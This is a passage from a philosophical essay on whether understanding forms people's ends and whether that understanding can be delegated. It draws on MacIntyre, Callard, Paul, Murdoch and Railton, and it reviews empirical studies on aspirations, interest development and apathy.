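MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good. Only the adult's offer connects them to chess, and the boy could have earned them by washing the car. For adults, the external goods are mostly money, status and prestige. People can get an internal good only by taking part in a particular practice or one very like it. MacIntyre adds that people without experience of a practice are poor judges of its internal goods.

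MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Farming is a practice but planting turnips is not, so boatbuilding presumably counts and fitting a single plank does not. The internal goods can include a way of living as well as a product. *Missing the point?* (2026) gives his example of portrait painting, where the goods are excellent portraits and the life of a painter. Ruth might come to value a sound hull, and also being someone who looks at how each boat sits in the water whenever she passes a harbour.

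The boy's case supports claim (2), that people form their ends largely through understanding, better than Ruth's wish to be useful does. Before he learned the game, he couldn't have wanted to play "a beautiful combination", even if he could repeat the words, because he had no idea what one was.

A follower of Hume will say that the boy always liked using his mind, and that chess turned out to be a good way to do it. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, makes a similar point about gymnastics. Only people who know the sport can see what is thrilling about an excellent pommel horse routine, but what they see is grace, strength and precision, which were not invented for gymnastics. Wolfson therefore doubts that new activities bring many new values.

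He may be right about the qualities, but people often want a particular thing that has those qualities. Ruth loves her brother partly because he is funny and kind, but she wouldn't exchange him for a stranger who was equally funny and slightly kinder. If someone offered the boy an hour of bridge that involved just as much analysis, he might well prefer chess. His general liking for mental effort helps explain how he came to want chess, but he now wants chess itself.

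The boy has to learn chess himself, because if his older sister whispers the moves to him, he gets the sweets without learning the game. But an adult who already understood chess judged for him that it was worth learning, and his interest in it may still become entirely his own. Likewise, Ruth's careers adviser may help her by suggesting boats, provided she then goes to the yard and learns about them.

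### The music student and her two reasons

The boy never tried to become someone who loves chess. Adults sometimes do try to care about something new, and the philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration.

Caring about something takes more than believing it is good. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) says she believes opera is valuable, but that her friends would be mystified if she went to Germany to hear it. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, she holds that someone who values opera believes it is good, has feelings about it, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and regards all of this as justified.

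Callard contrasts two changes in her own life. She had been a vegetarian, but while visiting relatives in Hungary she decided that a good guest should eat and enjoy what her hosts had cooked. She already valued hospitality, so she knew exactly what the change was for. She calls this self-cultivation. Her decision to study classics at Berkeley in her early twenties was different, because she could have given only a vague reason for it, something about a fulfilling life. She worked through thousands of pages of translation and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. Gradually she came to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and then responsible for keeping the texts alive for other people. She could hardly have started with that aim, since she came to it through the work.

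Agnes Callard's main example in her book on aspiration is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names this student Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad, who wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he comes to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any method of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music. She doesn't love music yet, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get to the end of a symphony, which a music lover wouldn't need to do. She also can't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from the class.

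Callard says that Jane acts on a proleptic reason, which is a reason to pursue a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp. Callard introduced the term in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). Such a reason has two sides. The near side appeals to Jane as she is now, and includes the grade and the chocolate. The far side is the value of music as she will see it if she succeeds.

Callard concludes that the grade and the value of music give Jane a single reason to listen, rather than two separate ones. This reason is double because Jane herself is changing. If she said that she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming to love it more than she does. If she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like Brad. If she fully had both reasons, she would already be a music lover, and it would be odd for her to enroll in a class on how to appreciate music.

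### How a value can be new and still be a person's own

Callard needs this idea to answer a dilemma that *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose Jane does end up valuing music. If this follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what they implied, and the value isn't new. If it doesn't, the value is arbitrary, and she can't claim to have brought it about, because it came to her much as an ulcer or an inheritance might. The regress argument posed a similar problem for Ruth, who seemed either to have wanted absorbing work all along or to have changed as though from a blow to the head.

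According to Callard, the later self sets the standard for the earlier one, and people get stuck here because they assume the reverse. Jane's efforts succeed or fail by the standard of the listener she is trying to become, whom she understands poorly at first and then better. Similarly, a translator's first draft of a difficult Greek sentence is good or bad according to what the sentence means, although she doesn't yet know what it means, and each draft helps her see what was wrong with the one before. Jane's idea of what is good about music is like one of these drafts. The value she comes to hold is new because her old values didn't entail it, and it is her own because she worked her way to it.

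Jane's present wishes and ideas cause what she does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. Callard claims only that judging whether those wishes and ideas are on the right track requires referring to a self who doesn't exist yet.

Katsafanas thinks ordinary reasons can explain all of this. He used to detest running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he kept at it, running got easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his own fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He had good enough reasons to run each day, though those reasons changed over time. He also doesn't think reasons need a special name when they combine. For example, a good tennis player wants both to win and to face opponents who might beat her. She wouldn't be satisfied by beating children, or by tying her own shoelaces together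 to make the match harder.

Wolfson objects to Callard's description of the student. Someone who was moved by a piece at a concert, and suspects there is more in it than she heard, already partly grasps what is good about music. She can say "I'm interested in it and want to know more," which fully explains why she enrolled. Wolfson thinks Callard overlooks this because Jane, the student in Callard's example, seems to get so little pleasure from music that she has to bribe herself to listen.

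These criticisms seem largely right, but they don't weaken claim (2), which doesn't depend on a special kind of reason. Katsafanas's story is a good example of the claim, because before he ran, he couldn't have wanted the particular satisfaction he later found in running. His account also suggests a simpler answer to Strawson's dilemma. Each step can follow from the reasons a person has at the time, even though the last want in the series doesn't follow from the reasons she had at the start.

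Callard's account is still useful on how others can help a learner. She describes two common ways of thinking about students, as children or as customers. Small children don't have to understand what their schooling is for, because their parents and teachers do. A customer knows what she wants before she enters the shop. Callard thinks college students fit neither description, because they are in college partly to find out what to want. They badly need mentors, but "not because they want to farm out the activity of grasping the value." An adviser who just tells Ruth "boats" treats her as a child, and one who asks what she wants and looks up a matching course treats her as a customer. The owner of the yard avoids both by handing her a plane and showing her what a fair curve looks like.

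### Choosing to become a vampire

In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a woman who has a single chance to become a vampire that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. She would gain immortality, great strength and new senses. All her friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they say it is wonderful. Paul argues that, whether or not she should rely on their reports, she can't find out for herself what being a vampire is like without becoming one.

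In *Vampires and life decisions*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Paul calls an experience transformative if a person has to undergo it to know what it will be like for her, and if it also changes her core preferences. Each of these features is a problem for the standard model of choice.

Suppose Ruth gets the offer. To calculate an expected utility, she needs to assign a number to life as a vampire, based on what that life would be like for her. She can make a rough guess about nursing, because she has sat up with sick relatives, but she has experienced nothing like being a vampire. Even if someone could supply the numbers, they might differ before and after the change. The human Ruth might give human life a 6 and vampire life a 2, while the vampire Ruth might give them a 1 and a 9. Paul asks which of them should decide. The model can't be used to settle this, because applying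 it requires a single set of utilities.

Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child. She suggests choosing based on "whether we want to discover who we'll become" instead of what the future will be like.

Callard agrees with Paul that nobody can fully appreciate certain values in advance, but she disagrees about what follows. Paul describes a single choice, with one self before it and another after, while Callard describes a long process in which a person gradually gets to know the value and adjusts as she goes. Many people, for example, have looked after other people's children and watched their friends raise their own before they become parents. On Callard's view, a woman who has done this already has some understanding of what she is choosing.

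Callard also objects to Paul's suggestion because a wish for new preferences is as much a reason to emigrate as to have a child. It would give Ruth equal reason to choose the yard, the hospital or the road to Santiago. But a month of planing larch gives her a reason to do more of that work in particular.

Callard and Paul also seem to differ about grief. According to Callard, Paul argues that it is irrational for a woman who wants a child and can't have one to grieve over this. If Callard is right that a person can partly grasp a value beforehand, the woman may know enough about what she has lost for her grief to make sense.

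How well Paul's account fits a case depends largely on whether the person can approach the change gradually. Wolfson points out that a babysitter can go home, and that many parents say the first sight of their own baby changed them at once. Paul's account fits those parents well. It fits Ruth less well because, unlike someone deciding whether to become a vampire, she can try the work at the yard for a month and leave.

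The boy who learns chess is a better example of understanding forming an end than Paul's vampire, because he comes to care about the game by seeing more of what is in it. The vampire may look ideal for the dependence view because no amount of delegated research could tell anyone what the bite would be like. But the bite itself changes what the person wants, and she would like blood afterwards even if she had learned nothing about it.

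### Murdoch's mother-in-law

The boy, Jane and Ruth all take up a new activity, but in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) Iris Murdoch describes a woman, M, whose wants could change without her doing anything that others can see. M thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert and tiresomely juvenile, and she dislikes D's accent and clothes. But M has excellent manners and never lets any of this show. To make sure that nothing outward changes, Murdoch suggests supposing that the young couple have emigrated or that D has died.

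M admits that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Over time she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than juvenile. Murdoch calls this way of looking "attention", a word she borrows from Simone Weil, and describes it as a just and loving gaze at an individual.

Murdoch concludes from this that people can choose only within the world they can see, and that seeing it clearly takes moral effort. By the time someone decides, most of the work of choosing is already over. Suppose that D is alive after all and comes home for the summer. The earlier M could choose between being polite to her at lunch and finding an excuse to be out. The later M can also want D's company and hope that D will come to like her. She had no such end before, because she did not see D as someone whose friendship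 she would want.

M may be fooling herself about her daughter-in-law, D. Murdoch accepts that some people would say so, and a mother has an obvious motive for deciding that her son chose well. But M began by listing the faults in her own view, including jealousy, and tried to correct for them. That is a reason to trust her new view more than the old one, although it doesn't prove it right. Someone who only wanted to feel better about the marriage could have told herself that D was charming without examining her own faults.

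Murdoch thinks that learning a subject trains the same kind of attention. She says that when she learns Russian, she faces a structure that commands her respect and doesn't depend on her. The rules for verbs of motion stay as they are, however much a student wishes they were simpler. Similarly, a plank fits or leaves a gap regardless of what Ruth wants, and if there is a gap, she has to look at it.

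It is hard to see how anyone could do M's looking for her. A friend might tell her that D is a lovely girl, and M might believe it but still wince whenever D spoke. But the friend could help a great deal by pointing out something D had done that M was too cross to notice.

### Whether the learner just wants to be cultured

Someone could explain Jane's case without supposing that she acquires a new value. Perhaps she has always wanted to be a cultured person, and music is one way to become one. Callard considers the philosopher Allen Buchanan's similar suggestion that people take up music out of a desire to be well-rounded.

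Callard answers it together with David Schmidtz's example of Kate, who wants a career and settles on surgery. Callard asks how Kate gets from the general wish to the particular career. If she picks surgery at random, the change isn't really her doing. If surgery serves some desire she already has, it is only a means. Callard concludes that Kate must gradually come to see what is good about surgery. This conclusion is hasty, because Kate could choose surgery as a means and later come to value it for itself, as the boy does with chess, which he first plays for sweets.

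A better reply uses MacIntyre's point about cheating. If Jane only wants other people to think she is cultured, she could memorise some opinions about Mahler and stop listening, and she would lose nothing she cared about. If she wants to *be* cultured, the objector has conceded most of what is in dispute. Being cultured partly means caring about music, books or paintings for their own sake, so she can't satisfy her desire until she comes to care about them in that way. And if she would still go to concerts after everyone stopped counting music as culture, her wish to be cultured doesn't explain why she goes now, though it might explain why she first enrolled.

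Wolfson describes a student who takes the class out of guilt at not appreciating music, and who would as readily study stamps or snail-racing. He says he has started projects for similar reasons, and at least some of the time realised partway through that he didn't care about any of it. This also counts against the objection. If a standing desire to be cultured were enough, it should carry people through whatever subject they picked, but evidently some find something in the subject and others don't. The difference may come from temperament as much as from understanding, and we could only find out which matters more by measuring how people's interests grow.

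### Whether learning can attach people to something worthless

A person could also learn a practice thoroughly, come to love it, and be wrong about its worth. Callard tries to rule this out in *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, a later chapter of her book. She argues that nobody can learn what isn't there, so if being a gangster has no value, nobody can aspire to be one. People can only have an ambition to become gangsters, which for her means pursuing it without learning why it is worth doing.

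This settles how to use the word "aspire", but it doesn't help a young man who is joining a gang. He has mentors, strict standards and a growing admiration for loyalty and silence, and he looks back on his former self with contempt. Joining the gang probably feels to him much as Berkeley felt to Callard. Wolfson sees no obvious problem with calling the gangsters' code of silence one of the young man's values. MacIntyre is more cautious than Callard here, doubting that any practices are simply evil but allowing that some may be.

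Harmless examples, such as astrology, are more common. Astrology takes years to learn, and its students can tell a careful chart from a sloppy one. Someone who began out of mild curiosity may come to love it. Some of its appeal is real, since the symbols are intricate and she enjoys working with them. But if she values it for predicting people's futures, she is mistaken. So learning a practice can make someone want something without showing that it is worth wanting.

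The best reply is that learning more would give the astrologer a reason, by her own standards, to stop valuing her predictions. If she wrote them down and checked them a year later, she would find that they did no better than guesses. A boatbuilder who checks her repairs after a winter at sea may find that some have leaked, but what she learns will normally help her make better ones. This test is a matter of degree, and it works best for practices whose results people can check. It helps less with chess, where there is nothing outside the game to check, though perhaps there is also less to be wrong about.

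It also helps to ask the learner what she now sees that she didn't see before. People often grow fond of things just because they have worked hard at them, and a learner whose fondness comes only from effort may have little to mention except the years she has put in. If Ruth has discovered something, she should be able to point it out to a visitor in the yard, even if he needs practice to see it.

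Neither check would stop the gangster. He may be able to point to his skill and to friends who would die for him, and learning more about extortion will only make him better at it. Extortion is wrong because of what it does to other people, and he has to attend to them to see that, much as M had to attend to D. The standards of his trade don't require him to. His sister may see the wrong years before he does, even if all she knows about the trade is that the baker down the road has started locking his door at noon.

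## What studies of interests, aspirations and apathy show

Claim (2), that people form their ends largely through understanding, is partly a claim about psychology, and several experiments bear on it. Their results are hard to interpret because people can change what they choose without changing their final ends. Suppose a thousand school leavers spend a day at Ruth's yard and forty of them later apply to work there. Some may have come to care about boats for their own sake, which would be a new final end. Others may have wanted an outdoor job all along and found one, which is a new means. A few may always have wanted to build boats but thought that yards never took beginners, so the day changed only their estimate of the odds. Only the first group clearly supports the claim, and the number of applications doesn't show how large that group is.

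### Telling boys what school pays

The economist Robert Jensen, in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), describes an experiment in the Dominican Republic, where most children finished primary school but only 25% to 30% finished secondary school. In 2001 interviewers questioned 2,250 boys in the last compulsory year of school, fifteen from each of 150 schools. Men in their thirties who had finished secondary school earned about 1,300 pesos (41%) more a month than men who had stopped after primary school. The boys expected a gain of only 329 pesos on average, and 42% expected none. At a randomly selected half of the schools, the interviewer ended by reading out the measured average earnings.

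Four to six months later, the informed boys had raised their estimate of the gain by 366 pesos more than the other boys had. Over the next four years they completed 0.20 more years of school on average. The share who finished secondary school rose by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. Boys from the better-off half of households completed 0.33 more years, while those from the poorer half completed almost no more, although they had raised their estimates by about as much. Jensen thinks the poorer families couldn't afford the schooling, but warns that he didn't design the experiment to compare rich and poor.

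In Jensen's experiment, interviewers gave some boys an estimate of what schooling pays that was higher than they had expected. About 54% of the informed boys raised their own estimate of the gain, compared with 27% of the others, and as a group the informed boys stayed in school slightly longer. They presumably wanted to earn a good living before anyone interviewed them, and they could take the interviewer's figure on trust without understanding how economists measure wages. This is how the separation view says delegation should work.

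Jensen left girls out because most of the girls in his focus groups felt they would never work and so wouldn't guess what they might earn. An experiment with girls might have provided more evidence about claim (2), because hearing the figures could have led some of them to want a career as well as to change their estimates of earnings.

### Four films in rural Ethiopia

Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026), in *The Future in Mind*, tried to change how far ahead people set their goals. They studied 2,112 adults from 1,152 households in 64 villages in Doba, a mountainous district where 4% of households had a cellphone and most people watched television about once a year at most. In 2010 they invited randomly chosen households to watch four fifteen-minute documentaries about people from similar places who had worked their way out of poverty. In one, a woman called Teyiba starts a business trading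 flour. In another, a man called Beshir plans and saves for three years to buy a water pump. Other households watched an hour of television comedy, a control group only answered the surveys, and nobody received money or training.

Five years later the researchers found 96% of the households again. Those that had seen the documentaries spent 36% more on their children's schooling than the control group, and husbands and wives each reported working nearly half an hour longer a day. The documentary households scored 0.25 standard deviations above the control group on an index of investment in education, and 0.21 above the comedy group. For every hundred documentary households, 16 people aged 16 to 20 had finished primary school, compared with 7 in the control group.

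These are surprisingly large effects for an hour of film. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the district's isolation made the screening unusually memorable, and they are cautious about expecting the same elsewhere. The result for finishing primary school also calls for caution, because it was not among the outcomes they had registered before the analysis. The comedy group also reported half an hour less leisure a day than the control group. A comedy seen five years earlier is unlikely to have caused this difference, which suggests that people's reports of their time are rough.

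Bernard and colleagues believe that the films worked by raising aspirations. They had asked people how much income and wealth they would like to achieve, and how many years of schooling they wanted for their eldest child. After five years, the documentary group gave higher answers. Their patience, willingness to take risks and beliefs about how much farming technology pays hadn't changed. Their beliefs about whether people or fate control a person's life shifted in the first six months, but that effect didn't last.

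These results don't show that anyone acquired a new final end. The survey measured only amounts of three things that nearly everybody in Doba already wanted. Before the screenings, parents on average hoped that their eldest child would get 14 years of schooling, and expected 13.5. The films may have led them to put more work and money into an aim they already had.

Much of the change in aspirations could also be a change in what people thought they were likely to achieve. Bernard and colleagues describe their measure of aspirations as close to the upper limit of what people believe is possible, and people's expectations for the next ten years rose along with their aspirations. A farmer who watches someone like himself buy a pump may simply conclude that he could buy one too. It is also not certain that the higher aspirations came first. Aspirations did rise soon after the screenings, but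 those early effects were less precisely estimated. By the later measurement, the documentary households had also become somewhat better off, and people with more may hope for more.

The films taught viewers little practical information, since the researchers chose people who had done things the audience already knew about, such as irrigating land or opening a shop. This fits Sinhababu's view that vivid images strengthen desires people already have. A defender of claim (2) could reply that viewers learned how a poor person gets from one step to the next, which they hadn't understood just from knowing that pumps exist. A study could test this by measuring what viewers understood afterwards and whether those who understood more also aimed higher.

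In a study in Madagascar that Jensen cites, Trang Nguyen compared stories about role models with figures on what schooling pays, and concluded that giving parents the figures was generally more effective. Bernard and colleagues report mixed results from the newer trials that try to raise aspirations, most of which have followed people only for a short time.

### Growing up near inventors

A person can become more ambitious without changing what they want to do, so it helps to look at the kind of work people take up. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patent records to tax records to trace about 1.2 million inventors, and followed many of the younger ones back to their childhood homes. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in early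 mathematics scores explained less than a third of that gap.

Children who grew up around many inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, and tended to invent the same kind of thing. Among people who lived in Boston as adults, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if women near them had done so, while men's inventions in that field had no such effect.

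A better school or a richer town could make a child more inventive in general, but would be unlikely to steer her towards pacemakers. So the match between fields is better evidence about ends than the overall number of inventors. But the match has several possible explanations. A girl in Minneapolis may have become fascinated by how a valve keeps a heart going. Or she may have wanted a well-paid technical job and had a neighbour who could get her an interview, in which case medical devices were a means. The effect of women inventors on girls could come from a change in what girls believe about their chances. For example, a girl who had assumed that engineering firms didn't hire women might have met a woman who worked at one.

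The study is also observational, although Bell and colleagues strengthened it by looking at families who moved. Children who moved to inventive areas when young were more likely to become inventors. But patents don't record why people became inventors. Someone who went into medical devices to be like an aunt she admired, and learned how valves work only at university, would look the same in the data as someone whose interest in valves came first.

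### Whether interest or knowledge comes first

*The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) divides the growth of interest into four phases. First, something triggers a passing interest, as when a child sees a magnet pick up a nail. The situation may then maintain that interest, perhaps because her class spends a month building a motor. In the third phase, an individual interest emerges, and she starts asking her own questions and going back to magnets without being told to. Finally, she may develop a lasting interest that survives boredom and difficulty. In the later phases, she both knows more about magnets and cares more about them.

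That pattern is to be expected if claim (2) is true, but it doesn't show that the knowledge produced the caring. Eleven years after the model appeared, Rotgans and Schmidt wrote in *Interest Development* (2017) that it still had "only limited empirical support". They followed 187 primary school pupils in science classes and concluded that repeatedly arousing a passing interest affects how a lasting one grows.

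In another 2017 paper, *The Relation Between Individual Interest and Knowledge Acquisition*, Rotgans and Schmidt examined whether interest leads to knowledge or knowledge leads to interest. They found better support for the idea that pupils become more interested as they learn more than for teachers' common assumption that pupils learn more because they are interested. This is some of the most direct evidence for claim (2), though a child who agrees on a questionnaire that science is interesting may not intend to do any outside school.

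Other findings fit the opposite order, in which interest comes before knowledge. According to *Exploring interest in education*, a profile of Suzanne Hidi published by the University of Toronto's education institute (OISE), children between two and five already have individual interests, which influence what they look at, play with and remember. A three-year-old who loves diggers didn't study them first, but she will soon know a great deal about them. A more recent account of the model, *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (2026), lists genetics, personal characteristics, other people and the design of the environment among the things that influence whether something triggers an interest.

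Liking and learning most likely cause each other, with a small liking leading to some learning, which in turn leads to a stronger and more specific liking. The word "largely" in claim (2) allows for the small initial liking, but nobody seems to have measured how much liking and learning each contribute.

People's theories about where interests come from can also affect their interests. *Implicit Theories of Interest* (O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, 2018) compared people who think interests are fixed and have to be found with people who think interests develop. Across five studies, mostly with students, those who thought interests were fixed were less curious about subjects outside the ones they already liked. In the last study, the researchers used short articles to persuade people of one theory or the other, showed them an engaging film about black holes, and then gave them a difficult scientific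 article on the same subject. Interest fell further among people who had read that interests are fixed.

The experiment doesn't show which theory is true, and losing interest in black holes one afternoon matters little. But it raises a problem for the advice that Ruth should consult her feelings and leave the research to others. If she believes that the right work will feel right straight away, she may give up on boats at the first dull chapter about adhesives and take her boredom as confirmation that boats were never for her.

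### How much interests change

The best evidence against claim (2) from this field is that interests are rather stable. *The Stability of Vocational Interests From Early Adolescence to Middle Adulthood* (Low, Yoon and colleagues, 2005) combined 66 studies that measured the same people's interests more than once between the ages of 12 and 40. Interests were moderately stable through adolescence, became much more stable between 18 and 22, and stayed that way for the next two decades. They were also more stable than personality traits. If people keep learning about the world until they are 40 and still like the same sort of work, learning may not change their ends much.

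In these studies, researchers usually score people on a few broad kinds of interest, such as practical work with tools, artistic work or helping others, and later check whether those who scored high still score high compared with everyone else. Ruth could keep the same high score for practical work while moving from having no idea of boats to caring about eleven particular ones. Temperament might well determine the broad kind of interest a person has, while understanding determines the particular things they care about.

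Interests become more stable at about the age when many people choose a course or a trade and stop sampling others. They may have found what suits them, or they may have few chances to learn about anything that would compete with it, as might happen to someone who has spent fifteen years in a county planning office. To separate these explanations, a study could follow adults who took up an unfamiliar subject by chance rather than inclination, and test whether their interests change more than those of adults who did not take one up.

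### When people know and don't act

Other studies examine what happens after a person has an aim. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour by 0.36. The typical person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated people, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64% of them. The gap may be wider for physical exercise, where Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found a change of 0.45 standard deviations in intentions and 0.15 in behaviour.

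Somebody who intends to run three times a week and never does still has the aim of running, just as Ruth still has her aim when she is lying in bed and should be at the yard. So such figures don't establish that knowledge has little influence on conduct, though people sometimes take them to. The studies show neither a new final end nor a new means, but they do show that researchers who count only behaviour will miss some changes in what people want.

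Patients with severe apathy are a much more extreme case. From the early 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These deep structures help to start actions. Such a patient may sit in a chair all day, though he is neither sad nor paralysed. If asked what he is thinking about, he may say that he isn't thinking about anything. Yet he may do well at a problem or game that someone gives him. Laplane called the condition a loss of psychic self-activation.

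*Disconnecting Force from Money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared thirteen of these patients with thirteen people who had Parkinson's disease. When the experimenter told them how hard to squeeze a handle, both groups managed equally well. When they could win money by squeezing harder, the people with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums, but the apathetic patients did not. Larger sums did make both groups sweat slightly more, so the apathetic patients weren't entirely indifferent to the money.

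So a person can know that more money is on offer, respond to it emotionally, and still make no more effort to get it. This is strong evidence that knowing and acting depend on partly different things in the brain, and it shows that understanding alone isn't enough to give a person a working aim. This doesn't contradict claim (2), which doesn't say that understanding is enough. Similarly, a plant's shape can depend largely on light even though the plant will die without water.

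Supporting the separation view requires a different kind of patient, one who loses much of their understanding but keeps their aims. People with semantic dementia come closest, since they gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean but remain energetic. Snowden and colleagues (2001), in *Distinct Behavioural Profiles in Frontotemporal Dementia and Semantic Dementia*, reported that these patients tend to develop narrow preoccupations and rigid routines. A man might do jigsaws for most of the day and insist on eating at exactly noon. This seems to fit the moderate reading of the dependence view, on which people who understand less have fewer aims. However, the disease also damages parts of the brain involved in emotion, so the loss of knowledge may not be the reason their interests narrow.

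### Rats, babies and ends without reflection

Animals and infants have aims without being able to reflect on them. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. When those rats returned to the lever, they pressed it much less than the others did. No pellets came out during this test, so the rats had not learned anything new from pressing. They had evidently been pressing to get pellets, and no longer wanted them. Similarly, babies a few months old kick much more when a ribbon ties one of their ankles to a mobile so that kicking moves it.

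Like the baby reaching for a bottle, these cases count against the strong reading of the dependence view but not the moderate one, since pellets and a moving mobile are very simple ends. A later experiment with rats poses more of a problem for both sides. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained well-fed rats to press a lever for food and then tested them when they were hungry. Only those that had already eaten that food while hungry pressed more than rats with full stomachs. The rats seem to have needed to learn by eating the food that it was worth more when they were hungry.

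Experience changed how much Balleine's rats valued an end, though they understood nothing about nutrition. That counts against the separation view, because the rats had to do the eating themselves. It also counts against claim (2), because the change came from tasting rather than understanding. If people work the same way, what Ruth gains at the yard may be mostly a taste for fitting planks, and may have little to do with her grasp of why the trade is losing money. Human ends can be far more complicated than a rat's, and it is hard to see how anyone could get a taste for keeping a building method alive without knowing that it is dying out. Tasting might still account for nearly all of the value people place on simpler pleasures.

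### An experiment that would tell them apart

None of the human experiments described here separates a new final end from a new means or a new estimate of the odds. One that did might start by asking 2,000 school leavers who have no plans what they want from a job and why, then randomly assign them to five groups of 400. For a fortnight, one group learns how a wooden boat is built and how a boatyard makes or loses money. A second sweeps the yard's floors and eats lunch with the same people. A third watches films about boatbuilders. Each person in the fourth gets a recommendation from an adviser who has studied the trade, has interviewed them and thinks it would suit them. The fifth group does nothing.

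Six months later, everyone hears the same accurate figures for pay, vacancies and trainee dropouts, then chooses among real training places. Anyone who chooses the yard is also offered a place in another trade that provides everything they had said they wanted from a job, such as the same wage, outdoor work or living near home. Their answers would depend on what had changed.

| What changed during the fortnight | Choice once everyone knows the odds and the pay | Response to the other trade |
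|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the odds or the pay | No more likely than the untreated group to choose the yard | Few reach this stage because of the fortnight |
| Knowledge of a new means | More likely to choose the yard | Most accept, since it serves their purposes as well |
| A final end | More likely to choose the yard | Many refuse, and can say what they would miss |

Some people would refuse the other trade out of habit, or because they had made friends at the yard. The floor-sweepers would have the same habits and friends, so comparing them with the learners tests claim (2) most directly. If both groups refused equally often, understanding how boats go together would have added nothing to being around boats. If the people with a recommendation refused as often as the learners, the recommendation would have worked as well as understanding, which would be strong evidence against the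 claim.

With 400 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, roughly the size of the effect on education in Ethiopia. The whole trial would need fewer people than Jensen interviewed, though it would need many more boatyards. A follower of Hume could still say that anyone who refused had an old and very general wish that only boats happened to satisfy. But he would have to say what the wish was, and the researchers could look for it in the answers that person gave before the fortnight began.

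## Whether a person can be told what is worth doing

Claim (3) of the dependence view is that the understanding that forms a person's ends must be largely their own. If this were false, people would lose little by delegating, because someone else could work out what is worth doing and tell them. This already happens in small matters. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the example of Dave, an unhappy loner who would be much happier with a cat but has never thought of getting one. A neighbour who knew Dave and cats could tell him this, and he could take her word for it.

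Ruth's choice is harder than Dave's, but an adviser who knew enough about her, boats and nursing might be able to make it for her in the same way.

### A fully informed version of oneself

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes what such an adviser would have to get right. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes in reasoning about means. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want A to want if he were in A's place. The question has to be about A because A+ has different needs. For example, A might badly need information that A+ already has.

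Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels wretched while travelling abroad and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel, and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful.

On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus gets the answer right because he knows those facts. A doctor who knew enough of them could give the same advice without becoming Lonnie-Plus, and Lonnie could follow it without knowing what dehydration is.

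This also helps Railton answer a complaint that David Enoch made in 2005 about theories of this kind. The complaint appears in *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of the debate started by the writer Gwern. People make sure that a watch's battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, they would have no reason to bother. Similarly, if a person's wants make things good for them, it is unclear why anyone should improve the person first. Railton can reply that the facts about Lonnie are like the time and Lonnie-Plus is like the watch.

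Railton also describes how Lonnie might manage without an adviser. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, drinks several bottles and wakes up feeling better. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, and he may never find out why. Like Balleine's rats, he has acquired a more suitable want with almost no understanding, but he had to try the drinks himself to acquire it.

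Railton thinks people learn many of their interests in this way, but that the process is unreliable, especially when a want affects how they feel only indirectly. He says people often live normal lives without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests. He also predicts that, other things being equal, people will usually judge their own interests better than third parties do, though he doesn't claim to have confirmed it. The prediction allows exceptions, so an adviser who had known Ruth for years, and had followed hundreds of planners who changed trades, might see what would suit her before she did.

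### Whether anyone could compare whole lives

Rosati (1995) calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Part of their appeal is that a fully informed Ruth would know what each of her possible lives would be like and could rank them. Several philosophers have argued that nobody could do this.

Richard Brandt defined "good" as "rational to desire", and considered a desire rational if a person would have it after vividly and repeatedly bringing to mind all the available information that could affect it. Velleman (1988) objected that the same facts can be brought to mind in different ways, with different effects on what the person wants. Ruth might learn how often patients die at night from either a staffing table or a nurse's diary, and only the diary might make her want to be there. An adviser who knows all the facts still has to decide how to present them, and could influence her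 choice without telling her anything false.

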